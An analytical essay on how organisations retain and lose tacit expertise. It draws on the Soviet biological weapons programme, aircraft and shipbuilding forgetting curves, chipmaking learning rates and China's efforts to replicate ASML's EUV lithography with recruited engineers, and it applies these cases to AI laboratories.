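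A second new site, Vector, is easier to interpret. The programme set it up near Novosibirsk in the 1970s and staffed it from the local university. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley describes the recruits as leading specialists in their civilian field, under a famous director, but with no experience of weapons work. Although experts from another Soviet facility trained them, the recruits spent about five years on practice experiments before they had the skills the programme wanted. She thinks they would have needed much longer without the trainers. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. The comparison suggests that good teachers save a lot of time, though the Americans were recalling when they felt confident, which is vaguer than the end of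 a training period.

Experienced people can struggle in a new building partly because some skills depend on their surroundings. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a young Belgian researcher who spent a year at a civilian laboratory in New York and mastered one delicate technique, but could not make it work back home. The people involved suspected the local water. The New York laboratory itself sometimes failed when its supplies varied, so it always bought from the same supplier. A team that moves has to find out which of its habits depended on the old site.

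*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* is a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan. It similarly argues that the essential skill lay in the staff's cumulative experience, which money, recipes and equipment could not replace.

### Secrecy, management and unstable teams

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames the Soviet programme's structure as well as missing skill. Her book describes that structure as "the complete opposite of what is required to use knowledge efficiently". The authorities avoided links between teams so that no one would know too much. Scientists often had no way to find out that someone elsewhere in the programme had already solved their problem. This did the most harm when one team handed its work to another. Moving from a laboratory sample to factory production takes constant discussion between the laboratory and factory teams, but in the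 Soviet Union they might work at distant sites and never meet.

Managers also punished failure, and some staff responded by reporting false results. Under Stalin, Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics had removed many competent biologists. Later, the KGB, the Communist Party and the state trade unions had representatives inside the facilities who interfered in scientific decisions. These intrusions interrupted work that depended on continuity. Studies of laboratories suggest that a newcomer needs to work beside an experienced colleague for several months to a year to pick up skills that neither can put into words. Teams also need time to learn to work together.

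The American programme had few of these troubles but still disappointed the military. About a dozen agencies had a say in it, it was reorganised several times, and it had low priority, so projects stopped and started. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, where General Leslie Groves kept politicians informed and funding steady, a role nobody filled in the biological programme.

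Several contributors to the symposium by Eden and colleagues, though, pressed her on how much tacit knowledge had to do with the failures, given how bad the management was. Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist, thought the long list of Soviet problems made it hard to see how the programme had produced anything useful. He concluded that its failure with newer methods was a poor test of whether those methods could work. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, complained that the book never defined success clearly. He also suggested that the programme's size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists places to hide from Moscow, whereas scientists in Iraq's much smaller programme could not hide from Saddam Hussein.

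She replies that a programme's fate depends on how all these factors combine, and that secrecy and bad management do damage largely by preventing people from learning from one another. On this view, they are part of the explanation from tacit knowledge rather than an alternative to it. She rejects the idea that Soviet scientists had much autonomy, and points out that South Africa's programme had complete freedom from political and military control, which its director used for personal gain. She credits the Soviet programme's achievements partly to a few facility directors and politicians who overcame these obstacles, though fragmentation kept their advances from spreading. This seems to concede part of Hymans's point, since a director who keeps the Party out of the laboratory gives the staff some autonomy.

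Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is probably right that the two explanations belong together, but that makes the Soviet timings harder to use, because secrecy and fear account for an unknown part of the five years at Vector and the delays at Stepnogorsk. A well-run company that moves engineers to a new factory ought to do better. A group that trains AI models in secret, in breach of a treaty, might do about as badly as the Soviet programme, because it would have to keep its people apart and choose them for loyalty. She argues that the 1972 convention slowed illegal programmes in this way, even though it has no inspectors.

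### Where the scientists went after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons scientists lost much of their funding, and Stepnogorsk was now in a different country from the organisation that had run it. Fearing that the scientists would sell their skills abroad, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in November 1992 to found the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It began work in 1994 and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, often with foreign partners. The Moscow Times (2011) reported that the United States and other donors had put $1 billion into the research laboratories through the ISTC, which had reached tens of thousands of nuclear, chemical and biological experts.

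That was not much money. If "tens of thousands" means 50,000 people, it comes to about $20,000 each over 17 years, and some of that must have gone on equipment and travel. The United States spent more than four times the total in a single year to keep its own nuclear weapons experts at work without nuclear tests.

Alessi and Lehman judged in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) that the centre had kept thousands of weapons scientists at home doing peaceful research. It is hard to know how many would have left otherwise. Carrigan found that the American-backed schemes to re-employ nuclear scientists had progressed slowly. If the schemes worked slowly and the feared exodus still didn't happen, most of the scientists may never have wanted to leave.

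Good figures for biological weapons specialists are scarce, but the pattern across Russian science is clear enough. Many leading scientists took posts in the United States and Europe, and thousands of others left science. The National Research Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) explains that some of this would have happened anyway, because the Soviet Union had built up more science than its economy could support. Those who stayed often depended on foreign money. Vladimir Fortov, a former head of Russia's main fund for basic research, estimated that foreign sources paid for about half of the country's basic science in 1995.

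There were some grounds for the fear. In December 1998 the New York Times reported that Iran had been trying to hire scientists from the old biological programme and that at least five had gone. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* describes a survey by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes. In the results they later published, about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less willing. Willingness to consider such a job is weak evidence that someone would take it. The survey also left out the institutes of the atomic energy ministry, which refused access, and the ISTC programme paid for the survey, which was evaluating that programme.

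Despite fears of a mass sale of expertise, records show a handful of people going to Iran and many more going to the West. The true number could be higher, since a secret recruit might never appear in any record. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having ever made biological weapons that could cause mass casualties, and the scientists who left are not known to have built another programme on the Soviet scale.

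The Stepnogorsk plant is an example of what could happen to the people who stayed. In 1993 Kazakhstan turned it into a company, Biomedpreparat, to make civilian products. The buildings were expensive to run, the workforce was too large, and the products cost too much to compete, according to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*. Kalmykov's *A Conversion Program Success Story* describes how American agencies then helped some of the former staff set up a laboratory for environmental and commercial testing. This work presumably maintained their general laboratory skills but left their specialised ones unused.

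Nobody knows how fast those specialised skills faded. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to work out how long expertise takes to disappear and found that the time depended on the surroundings. She believes a Soviet weapons scientist who had done no such work for thirty years would still have some of the skill. Recovering the rest would take time, but less than a beginner would need to learn it.

### Keeping scientists at home without keeping the team

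Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to think that some of the Western aid had preserved the weapons capability it was meant to dissolve. In the early 2000s she too had favoured keeping the scientists where they were. Her interviews then led her to distinguish personal knowledge, which one scientist carries, from communal knowledge, which a team builds together and no member holds alone. Much of the aid paid people to stay in their old institutes and do related research with their old colleagues. This did little harm at sites where the important knowledge was personal, but where it was communal, the grants kept a complete team in practice, ready to leave together or to restart the weapons work if Russia wanted it. The aid was also tied to the institutes, so scientists who left lost it. She would have preferred to help more of them leave the field.

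She may underrate a drawback of breaking up a team and sending its members into new careers, which is that they become harder to watch and each can still teach someone else. In 1992 Western governments worried more about a few desperate individuals than about a revived Russian programme. The institutes could not pay salaries, so keeping people where they could be found was a sensible first step. Two decades later Russia withdrew from the centre, and the donors no longer had any influence over whatever communal skill the grants had preserved.

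### Two lessons to test on AI

One lesson is that a team can be worth more than its members are separately. When Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make one of the programme's weapons, the scientist said it would be easy. She then asked the scientist to go through the job from start to finish. Every stage required the terrorists to know something else, until it was clear that no one person could know it all. Former American scientists responded the same way. Experts seem to forget how much their colleagues do for them. If this holds in AI, a group that leaves a laboratory together should get a new one working sooner than the same number of equally good people hired from different places. Moving should disrupt model training less than chipmaking, because code does not depend on local conditions such as the water.

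The other lesson is that a dispersal can destroy a capability and spread parts of it at the same time. How useful those parts are depends on who receives them. Iraq and Libya both bought centrifuges for enriching uranium, and inspectors found equipment still in its crates because nobody there could use it. A scientist from the Soviet programme would likewise have been most useful to a country that already had most of the other specialists. An AI researcher who leaves a broken-up laboratory would therefore add little in a place without chips or colleagues, but might supply the one missing skill to a rival already close to the frontier.

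## Aircraft and ship production, where forgetting has been measured

Unlike the weapons programmes, aircraft factories and shipyards left figures that can be used to estimate how fast a workforce loses its skill. They build the same large product many times and record the labour hours spent on each one. If the hours rise after a slack period, the workforce has probably become worse at the job, and economists can fit an equation to the rise. They use the term organisational forgetting for a measurable loss of production skill when output falls or staff leave.

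### The learning curve, with and without forgetting

In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, showed that the labour needed to build an airframe fell steadily as the total number built went up. Economists usually write this as

L = A × E^(−θ)

L is the labour that one aircraft takes, in hours. E is the factory's experience, which in the simplest version is the number of aircraft it has built so far. A is the labour needed when E equals 1, and θ (theta) sets how steeply labour falls as E grows. Each doubling of E multiplies L by 2^(−θ), so it always cuts labour by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which is 1 − 2^(−θ). If θ is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, so the hundredth aircraft takes 20% less labour than the fiftieth. Engineers came to treat 20% as the normal learning rate for aircraft.

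*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) points out that Wright was careful not to call the fall in unit cost with cumulative output a learning curve, and that he offered three explanations for it. Factories also buy better machines and change their methods over time, and in the equation all the resulting savings count as effects of experience.

In this version experience can never fall, so labour per aircraft can never rise. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple replaced the running total with a stock of experience that drains away:

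E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is experience in month t, and q(t−1) is the number of units the factory finished the month before. The retention rate δ (delta) is the share of its experience that the factory keeps from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the factory keeps all its experience and the equation is the ordinary learning curve. If δ is below 1, recent units count for more than old ones.

The experience of a factory with steady output then approaches a ceiling, because the factory eventually loses as much experience each month as it gains. Setting E(t) equal to E(t−1) gives a ceiling of q/(1−δ). Labour per unit levels off as experience nears this ceiling, and the factory can reduce it further only by producing faster. The learning rate now applies to each doubling of retained experience, which is much harder to achieve than a doubling of cumulative output.

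### Lockheed's TriStar

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStars, a wide-body airliner, between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars on them. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses the company's records of the labour that went into each of the first 238. The records cover work at Lockheed's Californian plants but not work on the wings and other large parts, which subcontractors made.

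At first, the hours needed to build each aircraft fell much as Wright would have expected. Aircraft number 112, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first had taken. Then the hours rose to a second peak with number 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Orders had collapsed and recovered in the meantime, and annual output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft over the whole run.

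This unevenness makes forgetting visible. In a steady production run, a factory that learns at 20% and forgets nothing can look the same as one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. At Lockheed, the total number of aircraft built kept rising while the number built recently fell and rose again, so the data can show which of the two the labour hours followed. But a plant may also sell more aircraft because it is having an efficient year. To account for this, Benkard used figures such as world GDP and the price of oil to isolate changes in output that came from outside the company.

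Labor hours per aircraft followed recent output. Benkard's preferred estimate of δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, is 0.960, with a standard error of 0.003. His estimate of θ is 0.63, which gives a learning rate of about 35%, meaning that hours fall by about 35% each time experience doubles. Allowing for forgetting cut the model's squared error from 12.9 to 2.9.

Layoffs seem to be the main reason for the loss. When orders returned, a company like Lockheed often could not get back the workers it had let go and had to train new ones. Its union contract made this worse by giving senior staff the right to move into better jobs as they opened up and to displace junior staff when jobs were cut. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. Individual workers may also have forgotten how to do some tasks, since they could spend four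 weeks on one assembly and so repeated those tasks only rarely.

The equation explains why the hours peaked while output was recovering rather than when it was lowest. A factory with experience worth 50 aircraft loses 4% of it a month, or two aircraft's worth, so it has to build 24 a year to maintain its experience. If output recovers from 8 a year to 16, the factory still loses experience faster than it gains it, and the hours keep rising.

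From 1978 Lockheed also built a shorter version of the L-1011, the L-1011-500, on the same line and with the same workers. Benkard estimates that experience building one version was only about 70% as useful for building the other, so the first -500 took about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. The two versions were very similar, so 70% is probably close to the most that would carry over between two different aircraft.

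Benkard tested several other explanations. A strike in late 1977 came when output was already very low, and adding it to the model explained nothing. If Lockheed had been paying idle workers through the slump, hours per aircraft should have peaked then, but they did not. An ordinary learning curve with a single upward step at the date when Lockheed began building two versions fits nearly as well as the full model with forgetting, with a squared error of 2.4 against 2.3. But hours began rising before that date and peaked after it. Hours for the -500 itself also kept rising for about two years. The case for forgetting therefore depends more on the timing of the rise than on the overall fit, and it comes from one product at one company.

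Benkard had data on output but not on staff, so the estimate cannot separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of skills fading among those who stayed. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, had records of both the work and the workers at ambulance companies, and found that individual skills decayed substantially. So even a company that keeps all its staff through a pause should expect to lose some skill.

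### Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple had tested their equation on the Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War. Sixteen shipyards delivered 2,699 of them in four years (Thompson 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). It was by far the largest production run of any class of ship, and economists have used it as a standard example of learning on the job. Argote and her colleagues concluded that the yards lost about 15% to 25% of their experience every month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

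Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and reports, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, a rate of forgetting that "may well be zero". *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that quotes an account by the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, gives Thompson's revised range as 3% to 6% a month. The two descriptions don't quite agree, but both put the loss far below the first estimate.

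The gap most likely exists because the earlier data did not show changes in which ships the yards were building, which Thompson's records made it possible to account for. Without that information, a yard that has just switched to an unfamiliar ship looks like a yard that has forgotten how to build the old one. The TriStar estimates have the same weakness on a smaller scale. When Benkard treated every TriStar as the same aircraft, the estimated monthly loss was 4.8% instead of 4.0%.

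There is also some doubt about how much the shipbuilders had learned in the first place. In an earlier version of the paper on learning, Thompson (1997) examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there rose substantially, but the yard was also adding equipment, changing its methods and using its capacity more fully. Quality also fell, with more ships developing fractures serious enough to endanger their crews. Together these changes explain virtually all of the improvement. If so, a later drop in output per worker at such a yard would not necessarily mean that anyone had lost skills.

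Some of the difference between the ship and airliner estimates may be real, since few workforces are reshuffled as thoroughly as Lockheed's was and airliners are produced slowly. But later work has mostly lowered the estimates, and a loss of 4% a month is a more reasonable starting point than 20%.

### What the rates imply after one year and after ten

If a factory with the TriStar's parameters stops production completely, after twelve months it keeps 0.96^12 of its experience, or 61%. Labour per unit is proportional to E^(−θ), so the next aircraft takes 0.61^(−0.63) times as much labour, an increase of 36%. The table shows the same calculation for the other estimates, using the TriStar's θ throughout, so the last column is only a rough guide for ships.

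| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after a year | Labour per unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, Argote and colleagues | 15–25% | 3–14% | 3.4 to 8.8 times |
| TriStar, Benkard | 4% | 61% | 1.36 times |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's range according to Hidalgo | 3–6% | 48–69% | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's lowest case | 0% | 100% | The same |

If the TriStar factory kept 96% of its experience each month, it would have 0.96^120, or about 0.7%, left after a ten-year stop, and the next aircraft would take 22 times as much labour as before. That can't be right, because the first TriStar, built by a workforce that had never made one, took only about six times as much labour as number 112. People who had once built the aircraft, or at least had the drawings, would need more than three times as much labour as those beginners.

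The equation goes wrong because experience in it can shrink towards zero. Even if Lockheed had kept up its best rate of 42 aircraft a year indefinitely, its experience would have levelled off at the equivalent of about 88 aircraft. Ten years of decay would reduce that to about 0.65, which is less than the value of 1 that the model assigns to a factory before it has built anything. The data also don't show what happens to a factory that builds nothing for a decade, because the TriStar line never stopped and produced four aircraft even in its worst year.

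The loss would probably slow down, because much of the forgetting at Lockheed came from people leaving and changing jobs, which cannot go on for ten years in a factory that has already lost everybody. People may also retain for a long time what they still remember after the first few years, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believed of Soviet weapons scientists who had been away from the work for thirty years. A better guess is that after ten years the factory would be roughly back where it began, needing up to six times as much labour as at its best, less any labour saved by records and surviving staff. The makers of Fogbank did somewhat better than starting afresh, taking about two years to relearn their process after a gap of a decade or more.

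A low retention rate also lets a factory recover fairly soon, because its productivity depends mostly on recent experience. With δ at 0.96, a factory that starts from zero and produces at its old steady rate regains half its former experience in about 17 months and about 90% in five years. At the halfway point, each aircraft takes 55% more labour than it used to. A real factory would take longer to recover, because inexperienced workers could not reach the old rate of output at once.

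### Learning in chipmaking

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) gives good estimates of how fast chipmakers learn. It covers 32 makers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, over seven generations of chip from 1974 to 1992. Irwin and Klenow found that costs fell by about 20% on average each time experience doubled. Chipmakers don't publish their costs, so they worked them out from prices and market shares. Most of the learning consists of raising the yield, the share of chips that work. As much as 90% of a new chip's output may be faulty at first, and under 10% later on.

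They also measured how much firms learn from each other. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so each firm learned more in total from others' production than from its own. Firms learned as much from foreign competitors as from domestic ones. A memory maker that lost its own experience could therefore have caught up partly by learning from its competitors, but not if every maker had stopped at once.

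Little of this experience carried over to new products. Making the previous generation of memory chip gave firms a useful advantage in only two of the seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market and five others left. Each generation lasted only three to five years, so much of a memory maker's experience would soon lose its value anyway.

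That finding is about newcomers to a working industry, who could buy equipment from established suppliers and hire experienced engineers. It does not show that the next generation of chips would have been just as easy to make if the whole industry had forgotten how to make the last one.

The newest estimate is for logic chips. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of what chip designers paid contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019, excluding memory. It estimates a learning rate of 22% (95% confidence interval 16% to 28%). A manufacturer learns about seven times as much from its own output of a given technology as from the same amount of foreign output. As with memory, foreign output is so large that it probably contributes more in total. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues find that some experience carries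 over between technologies, with a wafer of a different technology counting for about 18% of a wafer of the same one.

The 22% depends heavily on whose experience the model counts. If manufacturers can learn only from their own output of the same technology, the estimate falls to 4.5%, and if they can also learn from their other technologies, it is 12%. The estimate is lower without learning across borders because countries that take up a technology late, such as China, start with low prices that then fall slowly. This looks like poor learning unless the model allows for them having started with much of what the leaders had already learned. Goldberg and her colleagues think customers and equipment makers such as ASML may carry much of this knowledge between manufacturers, though their data can't confirm it. They also have to treat each country as a single manufacturer, because the survey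 does not name the factories.

Another study of memory chips, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, finds less learning once it accounts for firms making several products at once. It also finds that firms learn more early in a chip's life than later. Roughly 20% is therefore a reasonable middle value, but the actual figure could be considerably higher or lower.

None of these studies estimates a retention rate for chipmaking. Irwin and Klenow, and Goldberg and colleagues, both add up past output within a generation without subtracting anything for forgetting. Benkard noted in 2000 that economists had documented forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, where workers improve through repetition and staff turnover is high. In chipmaking, engineers study the output and adjust the process, and many of their improvements presumably stay in the machines'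 settings after the engineers leave, which would slow forgetting. If a chip factory did forget as fast as Lockheed, a year's pause would raise its unit costs by about 17%, because with a learning rate of 20% its costs depend less on experience than Lockheed's did.

### What the equations leave out

Both equations count only production as experience, so they leave out any gain from reading manuals or loss from destroyed records. Lockheed kept its drawings and procedures throughout the slump and still lost 4% of its experience a month. A company that had also lost its files would presumably lose more. Chipmakers make better use of records than most companies. American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025) describes how Intel and TSMC perfect a process on one production line, then copy the equipment and every step exactly in their other factories. A company that can do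 this has at least some of its experience in a form that would remain if the people who gained it left.

The TriStar estimates also don't measure the effect of losing or moving a plant, because Lockheed built the aircraft in the same buildings from start to finish. Lockheed did move production of another aircraft, the P-3 naval patrol plane, twice. Benkard reports that the first move, in the middle of production, had a disastrous effect on the programme, while the second, between two production runs, did little harm. Two moves are too few to prove anything, but the timing of a move may matter as much as the distance. The estimates don't measure the effect of losing suppliers either, because the subcontractors kept making wings throughout. The labour figures would have meant very little if they had stopped.

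The most serious omission from the equations is complete failure. For any amount of experience above zero they give a finite number of hours, so a factory that has forgotten nearly everything can still make its product if it hires enough people. That is reasonable for an airliner, where a slow or clumsy worker can usually redo the job, but it poorly describes Fogbank, which was useless, however many hours the staff put in, until someone noticed the missing impurity. Chips are between the two. A bad process usually still yields a few good chips, and engineers can learn from the faulty ones, but a factory that lacks an essential material or machine makes none.

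## Extreme ultraviolet lithography and China's attempts to copy it

Leading-edge chip factories have no substitute for ASML's EUV machines. No customer in China has ever bought one, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked their sale since 2019. Around that time China began recruiting chip engineers from abroad, and former ASML staff have since helped it build its own prototype. The project is a fairly good test of how much of a technology a few departing staff can take with them, although ASML itself has carried on as before.

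### How an EUV machine prints a chip

To print a circuit pattern, the factory first coats the wafer with a chemical that changes where light strikes it, and later steps carve the exposed pattern into the material underneath. An advanced chip needs dozens of these layers. The narrowest evenly spaced lines that a machine can print in one exposure have a width of about

R = k × λ / NA

λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the chipmaker's technique and cannot go below 0.25. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion scanners, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, they can print lines 43 nanometres wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and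 the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33, so with the same k it prints lines 12 nanometres wide.

The short wavelength also causes most of the machine's difficulties, beginning with the light source. The laser hits each droplet of tin with a weak pulse that flattens it into a disc, then with a much stronger one that turns the disc into plasma at about 200,000°C. It has to do this to tens of thousands of moving droplets a second, and the flying tin must not coat the mirror that collects the light. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who is now an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that a good source must be powerful and reliable and produce little contamination. A source can therefore make the right kind of light and still be useless in a factory. It took ASML and its laser supplier TRUMPF many years of running and repairing sources to learn to meet all these requirements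 at once.

Each mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light, and the light meets roughly a dozen reflecting surfaces, so only about 0.7^12, or 1.4%, reaches the wafer. If every mirror reflected 65% instead, the wafer would receive nearly 60% less light and the factory would make far fewer chips an hour. The mirrors' shape must also be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre. Zeiss takes months to make each mirror and has the skill to polish and measure them. ASML's engineers know what the mirrors must do, but most would not know how to make one.

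The circuit pattern is on a mask, which in an EUV machine is also a mirror. The machine lights one narrow strip of the mask at a time while the mask and the wafer move in step. The mask moves four times as fast as the wafer because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold. Magnets hold up and move the stage that carries the wafer, and sensors continually check its position. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a nanometre or two, the width of five to ten silicon atoms. Meanwhile, the machine measures the bumps and distortions of the next wafer on a second stage so that it can correct for them. ASML had already developed this two-stage arrangement for its DUV machines.

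Getting the machine's parts to work together is harder than making any one of them. When a mirror warms slightly, the image shifts and the stage has to compensate, but the stage's movement causes vibrations that can reach the mirrors. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes thousands of interdependent processes, with tolerances often smaller than an atom. The people who know how to balance these processes are ASML's assembly and test teams, and the field engineers who rebalance them in each customer's factory as the machine ages.

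Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001. It then took nearly two decades and billions of euros before ASML's customers sold the first chips made with EUV, in 2019. The one-watt light source that ASML counts as its first came nine years after the prototype, so for much of that time its machine worked but was nowhere near good enough for a factory. One machine now costs about $250 million.

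### The prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year and was testing it. Two people familiar with the project said the machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled nearly an entire factory floor. The team had tried and failed to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, then made theirs many times larger to get more power. The Chinese government and Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the work, did not respond to Reuters, so most of this rests on unnamed sources.

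The sources said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without the intimate knowledge of former ASML engineers. Recruiters looked especially for Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired, because they knew a great deal and had less to lose professionally. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light source technology. Lin's team at a state optics institute in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two people still working at ASML told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

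Hiring experts costs little compared with buying the machines. China's programme for semiconductor experts working abroad offered signing bonuses that started at between $420,000 and $700,000, plus help with buying a home. At $700,000 each, bonuses for a hundred recruits would total $70 million, less than a third of the price of one ASML machine. ASML can do little about this recruitment beyond enforcing confidentiality agreements and limiting which employees see EUV information. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer for stealing trade secrets, but the engineer filed for bankruptcy and still does business in Beijing.

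The project salvaged components from older ASML machines and used export-restricted components made by Nikon and Canon of Japan. It also bought parts from ASML's suppliers on the second-hand market, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. About 100 recent graduates worked on taking apart and reassembling components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera over each desk recorded the work, and anyone who successfully reassembled a component got a bonus. The recordings preserve some handling skill that otherwise only the graduates would have, but they can't show how ASML chose the dimensions of a part or what it had tried before.

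The prototype's main weakness is its optics. A state institute in Changchun got the prototype working by bringing the light into its optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement, and the team has struggled to obtain any comparable to Zeiss's. This is what one would expect if the skill needed to make each part of the machine lies with the firm that makes it. People who leave ASML can bring its knowledge of light sources, stages and assembly, but not Zeiss's knowledge of mirrors.

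Secrecy may also be slowing the work. Recruits received identity cards in false names, and one found former ASML colleagues there who were also using aliases. Huawei keeps its semiconductor teams apart, so they don't know what the others are working on. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blamed this kind of isolation for much of the waste in the Soviet biological weapons programme, and it ought to do at least as much harm when people are developing a machine whose parts must all work together. But the project has thousands of engineers and can tolerate some duplication. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing EUV light sources in parallel.

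The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Analysts had expected China to need a decade to match the West on chips, and ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The project took about six years from the start of its recruitment drive in 2019 to build a prototype that makes light, and would take nine to eleven years in total to produce a working chip if it meets the 2028 or 2030 date. This count leaves out the work Chinese laboratories did on lithography before 2019.

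Even 2030 may be optimistic. ASML took eight years to get from a one-watt source to one that factories could use. At that pace, a one-watt source in 2025 would be ready in 2033, though Reuters does not give the prototype's power. The Chinese team might be faster because it can skip approaches that its recruits saw fail at ASML. Making a few working chips on a test machine is also much easier than the reliable production that ASML's customers reached in 2019. By the time China has a machine fit for factories, ASML will presumably be selling a better one.

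### The suspicion that a real machine had reached China

Bloomberg reported that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's senior executives in meetings in June 2026 that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML denied the accusation and said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. Unnamed American officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but would not give Bloomberg any evidence.

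ASML defended itself partly by arguing that nobody could move one of its machines, let alone run it, without the company knowing, because the machines weigh about 180 tonnes, exist in small numbers and need constant servicing. This is fairly convincing for a complete machine in regular production, but much less so for parts. ASML's denial covers only what it shipped itself, so it is compatible with Reuters's report that the Shenzhen laboratory had obtained parts from old machines and second-hand dealers. A laboratory might also want a complete machine just to take it apart, in which case the machine would need no servicing.

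### What China could learn from owning a machine

A month later, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and colleagues asked how much China would gain from a smuggled machine or some of its parts. They think access would speed up learning about components and subsystems and reveal some of ASML's design choices. But it could not give China all the knowledge of how to integrate the machine, the experience gained through trial and error, the relationships with suppliers, or the ability to maintain it. China would need all of these to make and run EUV machines at competitive performance and scale.

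Someone who measures a part from an ASML machine learns its size, but not how far that size could vary before the machine failed, which other part ASML adjusted to suit it, or which designs ASML tried and dropped. The machine contains finished mirrors, but not the equipment that suppliers used to polish and measure them. A new machine also doesn't show how it will wear, so its owner has to find out by running it.

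The two brothers had made a similar argument about weapons in the journal *International Security* in 2019. They contrasted imperial Germany, which soon caught up with Britain's new battleships, with China, which was still struggling to match an American stealth fighter despite extensive spying. Modern weapons have become so complex, they argued, that copying them takes nearly as much skill as designing them. The same argument may well apply to EUV machines, which are at least as complex, and there is only one company to learn from.

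Reuters's account of the Shenzhen project partly supports Gilli and colleagues. If copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without ASML's veterans, then parts alone were not enough. But the account also shows how to get around the problem by hiring people who have the missing knowledge. Gilli and colleagues mention the prototype and the engineers behind it, but their main argument is about having a machine. An engineer who spent twenty years on the light source knows which designs failed and what tends to drift. No single recruit knows how the whole machine fits together, but a group from different departments could know quite a lot of it.

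Gilli and colleagues are probably right about "competitive performance and scale" for the next several years, but their argument doesn't show that China can't make any chips with EUV before the mid-2030s. A company that has to sell chips at a profit needs a machine that runs nearly all the time and spoils few wafers, while a government that wants a few thousand AI chips for its own use could put up with one that breaks down every week. The prototype's optics will be the best evidence either way. If Chinese institutes can make mirrors that print working chips by 2028, with no Zeiss staff to teach them, supplier knowledge was easier to replace than Gilli and colleagues believe.

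### Making advanced chips with older machines

China already makes fairly advanced chips without EUV. Its largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, uses DUV machines to produce what the industry calls seven-nanometre chips, though the name no longer matches any measurement on the chip. SMIC does this by multi-patterning, which means printing a layer's pattern in several passes, each filling gaps left by the previous one. Lines from separate passes can sit closer together than a single exposure with the same light would allow.

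Gilli and colleagues call the method inefficient, hard to scale and more likely to produce faulty chips. Every pass needs extra processing steps and must line up with the last one. If each extra pass spoiled 1% of the chips, thirty extra passes would leave 74% (0.99^30) of those that would otherwise have worked. The method becomes steadily less competitive at the five-nanometre generation and below, the generations used for the most advanced AI accelerators. Three of Reuters's sources said export restrictions had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips.

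Still, SMIC's engineers used multi-patterning skillfully enough to do what other chipmakers do with EUV machines, so a country can make AI chips without EUV. China continued to depend on ASML, though, because ASML also makes most of the immersion scanners that multi-patterning requires. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) cites an estimate of 350 advanced scanners operating in China, worth over $25 billion in total. The author is anonymous but claims thirty years' experience in lithography, and the number is rough.

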